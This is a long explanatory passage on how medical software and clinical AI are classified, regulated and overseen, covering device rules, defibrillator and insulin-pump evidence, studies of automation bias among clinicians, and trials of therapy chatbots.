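Regulators have to classify medical software before they know which hospital will use it, so they look at what it is for. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2014), a group of national regulators, published an influential scheme that sorts software into four categories, from I (low impact) to IV (very high impact), according to the patient's situation and how much the software's output matters to the decision.

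| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives care | Informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

"Drives care" covers software that guides the next test or treatment, such as triage tools or diagnostic aids. "Informs care" covers software that presents options or gathers information without triggering action in the near term.

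The definitions of the situations include all four properties. A situation is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to prevent death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. It may also be so urgent that the user has little chance to reflect on the output. In serious and non-serious situations, the user normally has more chance to notice a wrong recommendation. A serious situation counts as critical if lay people use the software without professional support.

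The scheme then combines these properties into one scale. A cancer that progresses slowly but is fatal if missed is critical in severity but non-serious in urgency, and the table has no separate place for that combination. One of IMDRF's examples is very similar to DERM. It is a program that analyses the structure of a skin lesion to decide whether it is malignant or benign. The program belongs in category IV because the disease may be life-threatening, may need major treatment and may be time-sensitive. If a dermatologist made the diagnosis with the program's help, the program would arguably fall to category III as an aid to diagnosis.

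European Union law is more explicit about reversibility. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation normally puts software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa. The software is instead in class III, the highest, if those decisions may cause "death or an irreversible deterioration of a person's state of health", and in class IIb if they may cause a serious deterioration or a surgical intervention. Software that monitors the body's processes is in class IIa, or IIb if changes in vital signs could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

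Read literally, the rule ranks a small permanent harm above a grave temporary one. A program that recommends an antibiotic that may slightly but permanently dull a patient's hearing could belong in class III, while a program whose mistake may put a patient in intensive care for two weeks, followed by a full recovery, could belong in class IIb. The words "may cause" are also very broad, since almost any wrong diagnosis can lead to death through some chain of events. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, warns that the rule could further weaken Europe's capacity for innovation.

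IMDRF includes preventing "long term irreversible consequences" in its definition of a serious situation, the middle level, while EU law puts irreversible deterioration in its highest class. The EU's official guidance reconciles the two by matching IMDRF's table to the EU classes, with every cell in class IIa or higher. The Commission updated this guidance in June 2025 (European Commission, *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1*, 2025).

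Manufacturers of class I software can generally declare for themselves that their product meets the rules. For class IIa and above, an independent certifier, called a notified body, must assess the product, and it examines the evidence more closely in higher classes.

Rule 11 may soon change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (16 December 2025) would simplify the device rules on the ground that several requirements are out of proportion to the actual risks. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, software whose wrong output may directly cause death or irreversible deterioration would stay in the higher classes, while software with more limited effects could move down. The Commission would also gain the power to change the classification rules later without a full new law.

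Lawyers disagree about how much difference the new rule would make. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) describes a wider set of lower-risk classes, in which some products would no longer need a notified body. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes modest and predicts that almost all medical software will remain in class IIa or above. Much may depend on what counts as direct harm, because the maker of a program that only advises doctors could argue that any harm, however permanent, comes from the doctor who follows the advice.

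The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament had scheduled its vote for December 2026. On 8 December the member states agreed their own position. *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from the German testing companies' association TÜV-Verband, criticised that position for reducing independent checks and weakening safety requirements for AI. Some of the association's members earn money from such checks, though the criticism may still be right. The existing Rule 11 applies until the institutions agree on a final text and it takes effect.

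A hospital can't learn from a device's class whether its own staff will catch an error in time. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), which supplements the 2014 scheme, advises manufacturers to categorise risk before they add any safeguards. It also notes that there is no agreed way to estimate how often software will fail, and suggests assuming that it will and assessing the consequences. This is sensible for a regulator, who can't rely on every customer's follow-up. But in the example of 10,000 decisions, good follow-up reduced the number of patients with lasting harm from 100 to 10, and the software would be in the same class either way.

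The newer document is more useful for describing a particular decision. It distinguishes four degrees of autonomy, including "conditionally autonomous" and "supervised". Conditionally autonomous software, such as DERM, filters out normal findings by itself and sends abnormal ones to a clinician. Supervised software acts without approval while a user watches and can stop it. The document also suggests asking whether a wrong output could cause irreversible deterioration and, separately, whether the user has enough time to review the basis for that output.

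### Defibrillators

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) makes a dangerous decision, whether to shock the heart, without a clinician's approval. It sits under the skin, usually with a wire into the heart, and measures the time between heartbeats. When the heart beats faster than a set rate for long enough, the device checks whether the rhythm comes from the lower chambers, where it can be fatal. If so, it may first try to stop the rhythm with a burst of rapid pacing. If pacing fails, or the rhythm is too fast for it, the device charges for several seconds and delivers a shock. Many devices check the rhythm again while charging and cancel the shock if the heart has recovered.

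The reversibility criterion calls for greater human oversight of such a decision, but a person could rarely respond in time. According to American Heart Association guidelines, the chance of surviving ventricular fibrillation falls by 7% to 10% for every minute without resuscitation or a shock. A patient who is asleep at home when it starts may have no one there to help.

*Amiodarone or an Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillator for Congestive Heart Failure* (Bardy, Lee and colleagues, 2005) reports the SCD-HeFT trial, which randomly assigned 2,521 patients with heart failure to an ICD, the drug amiodarone or a placebo. Over a median of nearly four years, 22% of the ICD group died, compared with 29% of the placebo group. Amiodarone made no significant difference to survival.

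The devices also made many mistakes. *Prognostic Importance of Defibrillator Shocks in Patients with Heart Failure* (Poole, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) examined 811 of the trial's patients who had an ICD. About a third received at least one shock. Of the 811, 141 patients (17%) received at least one inappropriate shock, meaning the heart was not in a dangerous rhythm of the lower chambers. Often the device had misread a fast but less dangerous rhythm from the upper chambers.

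Over those four years, ICDs prevented about seven deaths per 100 patients and wrongly shocked about 17. A shock is painful and frightening and cannot be undone, but most people would accept the risk of one to avoid death. The patient also notices a wrong shock immediately, and the device records the heart rhythm, so a cardiologist can find the cause and change the settings.

But inappropriate shocks may cause more than pain. Poole and colleagues found that patients who had one were about twice as likely to die as those who had not. This doesn't prove that the shocks caused the deaths, because sicker hearts are more likely to race in ways that trigger a shock by mistake.

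A later trial tested whether the devices acted too quickly. In *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming*, Moss, Schuger and colleagues (2012) compared three ways of programming ICDs in 1,500 patients:

| Programming | When the device treats | Patients with inappropriate treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | After 2.5 seconds at 170–199 beats a minute, or 1 second at 200 or more | 20% |
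| High-rate | After 2.5 seconds at 200 or more | 4% |
| Delayed | After 60 seconds at 170–199, 12 seconds at 200–249, or 2.5 seconds at 250 or more | 5% |

The figures cover an average of 1.4 years and include pacing as well as shocks. High-rate programming reduced the risk of death by 55% compared with conventional programming. The reduction with delayed programming was 44%, but it could have been due to chance. Neither significantly increased fainting, though an increase might have been expected if the devices were leaving dangerous rhythms untreated.

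The delayed settings show the value of keeping a decision open, even for seconds. Many fast rhythms stop by themselves, so a short wait can show whether treatment is needed. The device waits less time when the rhythm is faster, because delay is then more dangerous. The software still made the decision, and patients did better because people had studied its errors and changed when it acted.

### Automated insulin delivery

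People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to stay alive, but too much can lower their blood glucose enough to make them lose consciousness or die. An automated insulin delivery system has a sensor that estimates glucose every few minutes, a pump that delivers insulin, and a program that adjusts the dose. Most are called "hybrid" closed-loop systems because the user still enters meals. The program often runs for hours while the user sleeps.

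A wrong dose could be fatal, and nobody can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it. But the program works in small steps. If it gives slightly too much, the next readings will show glucose falling, and the program can reduce or stop the flow. The user can also eat sugar, or a relative can give glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose. There is usually time to notice and correct the error before it causes severe harm.

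*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) compared such a system with a pump and sensor that users controlled themselves. The share of time with glucose in the target range rose from 61% to 71% among the 112 people with the automated system and stayed at 59% among the 56 others. The automated group also spent slightly less time with low glucose. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose, but one person in the automated group developed diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids caused by too little insulin.

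One case in a small trial is weak evidence, but registry data also suggest a problem with ketoacidosis. In *Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis in young people*, Karges and colleagues (2025) compared about 7,100 users of automated systems with about 6,800 users of pumps that they controlled themselves. Users of automated systems had fewer comas from low glucose (0.62 per 100 patient-years compared with 0.91) but more ketoacidosis (1.74 compared with 0.96). The researchers did not assign the treatments at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of these results.

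When glucose keeps rising in someone using an automated insulin pump, a blocked or dislodged tube is a plausible cause. The program responds by ordering more insulin, but it may not detect that none is reaching the body. More frequent adjustments don't help, because every correction goes through the same tube. The user needs a separate way to detect the failure, such as a blood ketone test when glucose stays high, and an insulin pen to inject insulin without the pump.

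EU law treats these systems as high-risk but doesn't require a person to approve each dose. Rule 22 of the Medical Device Regulation puts devices in class III if they both diagnose and treat in a way that largely determines the patient's care, such as closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators. Manufacturers must produce strong evidence before selling them. During use, a person can still switch an insulin pump back to manual mode, and a clinician can suspend an ICD's shocks by holding a magnet over it.

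## Choosing oversight that catches errors

A person who can switch an insulin pump to manual mode oversees it without approving each dose. The reversibility criterion does not specify which kind of oversight a decision needs. Some kinds stop or undo an error in time to help the patient, while others only protect later patients by helping someone find and fix its cause.

### Four forms of oversight

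Hospitals can choose among four main arrangements. Because staff are often busy, it is worth asking what happens under each one if nobody responds.

| Form | If nobody responds | Suits | Errors likely to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Nothing happens | Irreversible decisions that can wait and are few enough to think about | Those the reviewer would also make, or accepts without checking |
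| Escalation of uncertain cases | Clear cases go ahead and uncertain ones wait | Large numbers of mostly easy cases | Those the software makes confidently |
| Delay with a chance to cancel | The action goes ahead | Decisions where inaction is dangerous and someone is watching | Those nobody notices in time |
| Later audit | The action has already happened | Decisions that staff can still correct, or that are too fast for anyone to check | All of them, until someone fixes the cause |

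A delay has to be long enough for a person to notice the message and think, but short enough not to harm the patient. A nurse at the bedside might have two minutes to cancel a change to an infusion. Ventricular fibrillation allows no such delay, so people mainly check an implantable defibrillator's decisions afterwards.

An audit has to check enough decisions to be informative. If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%, because a sample of that size would contain no errors only about 5% of the time if the rate were 1%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% in the same way takes about 3,000 decisions.

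Hospitals can also combine these forms of oversight. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes AI agents that fetch records and do calculations by themselves but need a clinician's approval for high-impact actions. A service can start by requiring approval and relax that requirement later, which is why Utah's prescription pilot starts with physician review.

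### What a reviewer adds

In the earlier example, software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. Suppose a clinician reviews every decision before it takes effect and catches 60% of the errors.

```
harms prevented = decisions × error rate × share not undone in time × share caught

nothing can be undone:  10,000 × 1% × 100% × 60% = 60   (100 falls to 40)
90% can be undone:      10,000 × 1% × 10%  × 60% =  6   (10 falls to 4)
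```

The same amount of review prevents ten times as much lasting harm when none of the errors can be undone. This is a good argument for reviewing irreversible decisions more, in line with the reversibility criterion.

But review takes time, and every patient waits for it, including the 9,900 for whom the software was right. If no errors can be undone, review does more harm than good once the delay injures more than 60 of the 10,000 patients, or 0.6%. If staff can undo 90% of errors, the limit falls to 0.06%. The limit also falls as the software improves. If the software made a tenth as many errors, the reviewer would have a tenth as many to catch, but patients would wait just as long.

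The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- An injury from delay is as severe as a lasting harm from a wrong decision. If the delay costs a patient a day of pain but an error could kill, a hospital should tolerate far more injuries from delay.
- The reviewer never overturns a correct decision. If the reviewer wrongly overturned 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions and each caused lasting harm, review would add 99 harms and prevent at most 60.
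- The errors that a reviewer misses are as easy to undo later as the others. Subtle errors may be harder to spot at both stages, in which case more than four patients would suffer lasting harm in the second example.
- The reviewer catches 60% however many cases there are and however rarely the software is wrong.

### Whether reviewers notice errors

A recent study appears to support a figure of about 60%. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions, then showed them a language model's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. When the model was wrong, physicians who had first answered correctly kept their answer 64.6% of the time.

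That figure leaves out the cases where both the model and the physician were wrong. The study's counts imply 44 of these, and the physician did not reach the right answer in any of them. With these included, physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where the model was wrong, or 34%. At that rate, review would reduce the 100 lasting harms to 66 instead of 40, because it does little about errors that the reviewer would have made alone.

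Cited sources made the physicians less likely to catch the model's errors. Those who had first answered correctly resisted the model's error in 23 of 25 decisions when no cited source seemed to support it, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. These numbers are small, and some questions may have been more confusing than others. Overall, the model still raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

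Randomised trials give better evidence that wrong advice causes mistakes. In 2025 a trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians six written cases and let them consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, scores in those cases were about 28 points lower. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included critically evaluating AI output, so training alone does not prevent automation bias.

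Experienced reviewers catch more of an automated system's errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which presumably built the readers' trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, a much higher error rate than a screening service would accept.

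The way software presents its advice also affects how many errors people catch. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses followed a wrong top suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases. Those who saw a single diagnosis, with or without step-by-step reasoning, followed a wrong one in about 25% to 31%. A list may make doctors less likely to consider a diagnosis that is not on it. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working without AI.

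Explanations don't always help clinicians catch AI errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when visual explanations accompanied them.

Warnings about particular cases look more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light can direct attention only to errors that the other models detect, so an error they all miss might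 get a green light and less scrutiny than it would have without one.

Physicians did much better in a simulated intensive care ward. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, asked 38 physicians to set drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers then showed the physicians an AI recommendation and asked whether they would stop it if a machine were about to carry it out. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if requests for senior help are counted.

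This is encouraging for a system that gives staff a chance to cancel. But the unsafe doses were extreme, and the physicians were under no time pressure. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. At these rates, reviewing the 10,000 decisions would catch 83 errors and overturn about 2,870 correct decisions. Most of those overrides might do no harm, because doctors often have a reasonable plan of their own. But if nothing can be undone and 3% of the overrides caused lasting harm, review would do more harm than good.

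Two other studies suggest that automation bias is not inevitable. In a randomised crossover trial with pathologists, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists adopted its error in only 12. In a trial conducted in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, doctors who received a chatbot's assessment wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not. The doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot, but the analysis did not test whether they caught its mistakes.

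Published catch rates vary too much for a hospital to rely on one, so it has to measure how many errors its own reviewers catch with the hospital's software and at their normal speed.

### Whether people improve on the software

A reviewer who catches errors may also make good output worse, so the overall result matters more than the catch rate. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining the two tended to improve results when people alone outperformed the AI, and to worsen them when the AI alone outperformed people.

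The experiments in that review were published by mid-2023, so few used modern language models. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early randomised trial, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Later trials have found that clinicians clearly benefit from using AI, but little sign that they improve on the AI's own performance.

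*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with the clinician's and pointed out disagreements. Seventy clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87%, not significantly different from either combination. When clinicians saw the AI's opinion after giving their own, their final diagnosis and next steps improved in 36% of cases and got worse in 8%.

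In the study, overall scores did not differ significantly whether clinicians gave their opinion before or after seeing the AI's, and clinicians did better on the diagnosis and next steps when they saw the AI's first. However, the AI was usually right, and an independent first opinion should help most when the AI is wrong.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with a stronger model. It gave 101 US generalist physicians real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those without AI, but scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out good suggestions that the AI had made. If they had included all of these suggestions, their plans would have been better than both the ones they wrote and the AI's.

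In the same study, more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test. Omissions are hard for a reviewer to notice because every item in a plan can be correct while the plan is still dangerous. A hospital could ask the reviewer what is missing before asking for approval. Wu and colleagues also had AI models review one another's plans. This helped when a strong model did the final review, and teams of models from different companies did better than teams from one company, presumably because their mistakes overlapped less.

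Human oversight adds more when the software performs poorly. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first tested a treatment model on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations looked better than the doctors' decisions overall, but this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case. The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians up to six complex written cases and randomly assigned the form of the AI's advice.

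Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation chose a treatment that experts considered optimal in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had always followed the recommendation, the figure would have been 31.8%. Showing several options, or options to avoid, worked no better than giving no advice.

When a recommendation was poor, physicians often changed it to a similar treatment, such as a slightly different dose. These adjusted plans were usually better than plans that differed greatly from the recommendation. Software that offers only "approve" and "reject" buttons would make such corrections harder, so for decisions with many possible answers, the reviewer should be able to edit the proposal.

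Before a hospital adds a reviewer, it needs to test the software alone, clinicians alone, and clinicians with the software on the same cases. If the software alone does best by a wide margin, having clinicians routinely approve its decisions may make care worse, and their time may be better spent on audits or difficult cases.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers also need to keep the skill to do the task themselves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced software to highlight polyps during colonoscopy. They compared examinations from before the software was introduced with later ones in which doctors worked without it.

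The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The HMP Global Learning Network reports that the link with AI exposure remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The study was observational, so another change at the centres, such as a heavier workload, could explain part of the fall.

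The study measured how well doctors perform colonoscopy, not how well they review software, but the two skills probably overlap. If reviewers' catch rate fell from 60% to 45% over several years, lasting harms in the example would rise from 40 to 55, even if the software stayed the same. Hospitals can guard against this by having staff do some cases without AI and tracking the results. Working without AI also keeps staff able to take over when the software fails.

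### Delegating only the reliable cases

If reviewers have limited attention, a hospital can reserve it for the cases where it helps most. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that assigns each case to the AI alone, the clinician alone, or the clinician with the AI's advice.

They apply this to COBIx, a program that reads biopsies from the large bowel, 30% to 40% of which are normal. The program first rejects slides that are out of focus or contain the wrong tissue, which a pathologist then reads. It classifies the rest as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormal. A slide with even a small area showing signs of cancer counts as abnormal, and a pathologist must see it.

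The program would report a biopsy on its own only if it was confident that the tissue was normal and the doctor who took the biopsy had also seen nothing abnormal. If the two disagreed, a pathologist would decide. Biopsies from patients who have had a transplant could go straight to a pathologist, because developers have not trained the program to recognise a rare complication that these patients can develop.

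Suppose a confidence threshold lets software decide 6,000 of the 10,000 cases alone, with an error rate of 0.2%. That makes 12 errors, and the other 88 are among the 4,000 cases that go to a reviewer. If the reviewer catches 60% of these, about 35 remain, for a total of 47. Reviewing every case would leave 40 errors, so the hospital reviews 60% fewer cases but accepts seven more errors. If the extra time per case raises the reviewer's catch rate to 68%, the total falls to about 40, the same as with full review. Fewer patients also have to wait.

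The method depends on the confidence score. If a program gives a score of 0.9 to a group of cases, it should be right in about 90% of them, but neural networks tend to be overconfident. The software releases confident mistakes without review, so the hospital still has to audit a sample of the cases the software decided alone. Jia and colleagues don't think confidence is enough, so they add conditions about the patient's history and the seriousness of the result.

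They also warn against overestimating the savings. The cases the AI handles alone are usually the quickest for a clinician, so removing 40% of the cases may remove much less than 40% of the work. Trainees may also see too few normal cases to learn what normal looks like.

Delegating a decision to an AI system could be fairer to clinicians. Jia and colleagues call a clinician a "liability sink" if they take the blame for the system's error without having been able to judge its output properly. When the AI decides alone, no clinician takes that blame. But the people who audit its decisions could become liability sinks instead, so the hospital and the manufacturer need to agree in advance who is responsible for errors.

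### European and US rules

The EU's AI Act covers most medical AI that needs assessment by a notified body, as well as software that triages patients in emergency care. Article 14 requires developers to design these "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
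- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- stop the system safely

Article 26 adds that organisations using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. It does not require a person to approve every medical decision, so a hospital could in principle use any of the four forms. It specifies what the overseer must be able to do, but sets no minimum share of errors to catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, given how much the wrong advice affected the trained physicians in Pakistan.

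Under the original Act, these duties would apply to emergency triage software from 2 August 2026 and to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission's separate proposal on medical devices would also move AI in those devices to a part of the Act under which Article 14 no longer applies to it directly.

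US law treats the clinician's ability to review advice as a reason for lighter regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device, but only if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations rather than rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify.

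The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, treats software for time-critical decisions as a device because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. For example, a program that warns of a stroke in progress would need to meet the FDA's requirements for devices, while one that suggests treatments for long-term high blood pressure might be exempt. The FDA examines the software more closely in urgent cases because it can't count on the clinician to catch errors, but it does not require a slower decision or a second person.

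### Signs that oversight has become nominal

Even a careful reviewer may accept almost every decision. In the example, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and never overturns a correct decision rejects 60 of 10,000 decisions and accepts the other 99.4%.

A hospital therefore has to compare the number of rejections with the number it expects. At a 1% error rate, this reviewer should reject about six decisions in every 1,000. If the reviewer rejects none in 1,000, then almost certainly either the reviewer is catching fewer than 60% of errors or the software is making fewer errors than expected. An independent audit of the accepted decisions can show which. A sudden fall in rejections is also worth investigating, especially if the software has not changed.

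Review times are easier to interpret. The physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study spent a median of 106 seconds on each sepsis decision, and the clinicians in Everett and colleagues' trial spent more than ten minutes on each full diagnostic case. Simple images take less time to review, but someone who approves a complex treatment plan in five seconds can't have read the patient's record.

Before the service starts, a manager can calculate how much time reviewers will have for each decision. If one reviewer works 160 hours a month and has 10,000 decisions to approve, each decision gets about 58 seconds, even with no breaks. At 106 seconds each, the work needs nearly two full-time reviewers, and at ten minutes each it needs more than ten. A budget for only one reviewer therefore limits how carefully that person can check each decision.

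In one extreme example, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 claims they refused over two months, after an algorithm had flagged them. Cigna disputed the report. A doctor's signature given that quickly shows who approved a refusal, but it isn't evidence that anyone considered the patient's case.

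The most direct test of whether reviewers catch errors is to put known errors into the review queue, with a safeguard that keeps them from reaching patients. If reviewers approve 45 of 50 planted errors, they catch about 10%. In the example where nothing can be undone, review at that rate would leave about 90 patients with lasting harm instead of 40, and all 10,000 would still have to wait for approval.

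## Testing whether care needs a human relationship

The reviewers discussed so far are there to catch errors, so they would be unnecessary if the software made none. The relational criterion requires a person wherever the aim of the care depends on human connection, even if the software is always right. To apply it, a health service has to find out which care depends on that connection. This is hard because the criterion combines two claims that need different kinds of evidence.

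### A causal claim and a moral one

The claim that care needs a human relationship can be causal, meaning that patients do better because a person is caring for them, or moral, meaning that a sick person is owed another person's attention whether or not it improves their health.

Suppose a nurse sits down with a woman to explain a scan showing that her breast cancer has spread. If the conversation makes her more likely to take her tablets, the causal claim is true of this task, and a trial could show it. If a trial instead found that women who read the news on a screen did just as well on every measure, the claim would be false for this task, but many people would still think it wrong to leave her alone with a screen.

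Researchers can test the causal claim by giving some patients a treatment from a person and others the same treatment from software. They also need a third group that gets the treatment without personal contact from a person or software. If all three groups do equally well, the treatment does not need a person, but researchers can infer little from this about treatments in which contact matters more.

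Health outcomes can't refute the moral claim, but arguments can count against it. The claim is hard to defend if it also rules out care that everyone accepts, such as a laboratory machine measuring potassium unattended. It is weaker for patients who would rather not deal with a person. It also isn't a reason to avoid automating a particular decision if patients can get the attention they are owed at another point in their care.

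The criterion refers to "therapeutic goals", which suggests the causal claim that a human relationship improves outcomes. If a hospital keeps a therapist for that reason and automated care turns out to have equal outcomes, the hospital may be tempted to appeal instead to what patients are owed. It can, but it needs a separate argument for that.

### The alliance between patient and therapist

Psychotherapy researchers have for decades measured the relationship between patient and therapist, which they call the therapeutic alliance. It includes their bond and their agreement on goals and tasks. Researchers usually measure it by asking patients to rate statements such as "My therapist and I respect each other".

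*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 studies covering more than 30,000 patients. The correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.278 for face-to-face therapy and 0.275 in 23 studies of internet therapy. The correlation was positive across types of treatment, countries and ways of measuring the alliance. Squaring 0.278 gives 0.077, so alliance statistically accounts for about 8% of the variation in patients' outcomes.

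The link is consistent, but it does not show that the alliance makes people better. Patients who are already improving may like their therapist more as a result. Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, pooled data on individual patients and found that alliance and symptoms influenced each other early in treatment. Some of the correlation may therefore arise because recovery improves the relationship.

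Even if the alliance helps, it might not have to be with a human. Two of its three parts are agreement on goals and on tasks, and a patient can discuss both with a program. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 adults with depression or anxiety who used a chatbot from Slingshot AI. Those who reported a stronger early alliance with the chatbot tended to improve more, much as patients do with human therapists. The study had no control group, and 57% of the users were in a group that did not respond. But the correlation can't be good evidence that patients need a human therapist if it also appears without one.

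Outside psychotherapy, researchers have deliberately changed the relationship between clinician and patient. *The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes* (Kelley, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2014) pooled 13 randomised trials in which some clinicians learned, for example, to communicate better or show more empathy. The outcomes included blood pressure, pain and weight loss. The review excluded mental health care.

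The average effect was small (a standardised difference of 0.11) but statistically significant. This means the average patient of the trained clinicians did better than about 54% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. Five of the 13 trials changed only the relationship. The other eight added something else, such as leaflets or coaching for patients, which could explain some of the benefit.

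Kelley and colleagues point out that aspirin's effect on heart attacks is smaller on the same scale, at 0.06. This comparison slightly overstates the importance of the relationship, because preventing a few heart attacks is worth much more than slightly reducing many people's pain. The trials compared a better relationship with an ordinary one. Patients in both groups saw a clinician, so the results can't show how patients would do without one.

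### Therapy from a chatbot

Chatbot trials come closer to removing the person. The best known is *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025), which tested Therabot, a program developed at Dartmouth College. It randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot or join a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores in the depressed group had fallen by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list. The other two groups also improved more with Therabot, and the differences remained at eight weeks. Users rated their alliance with the program about as highly as outpatients in other studies rated theirs with a therapist.

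People on a waiting list get no attention, while Therabot users had daily reminders and something new to try. Any of this could have helped, so the trial can't show how Therabot compares with a therapist or even with another app. Staff also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Heinz, a psychiatrist, said in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

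A later trial compared a therapy app with no treatment and with a tougher alternative, ordinary ChatGPT. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to one of the three for three weeks. On one of two depression measures, both chatbots did moderately better than no treatment (standardised differences of 0.47 and 0.44). Neither clearly improved anxiety or well-being, and the therapy app did no better than ChatGPT. The participants were not in psychiatric treatment, and only 39% of those with the app completed every session.

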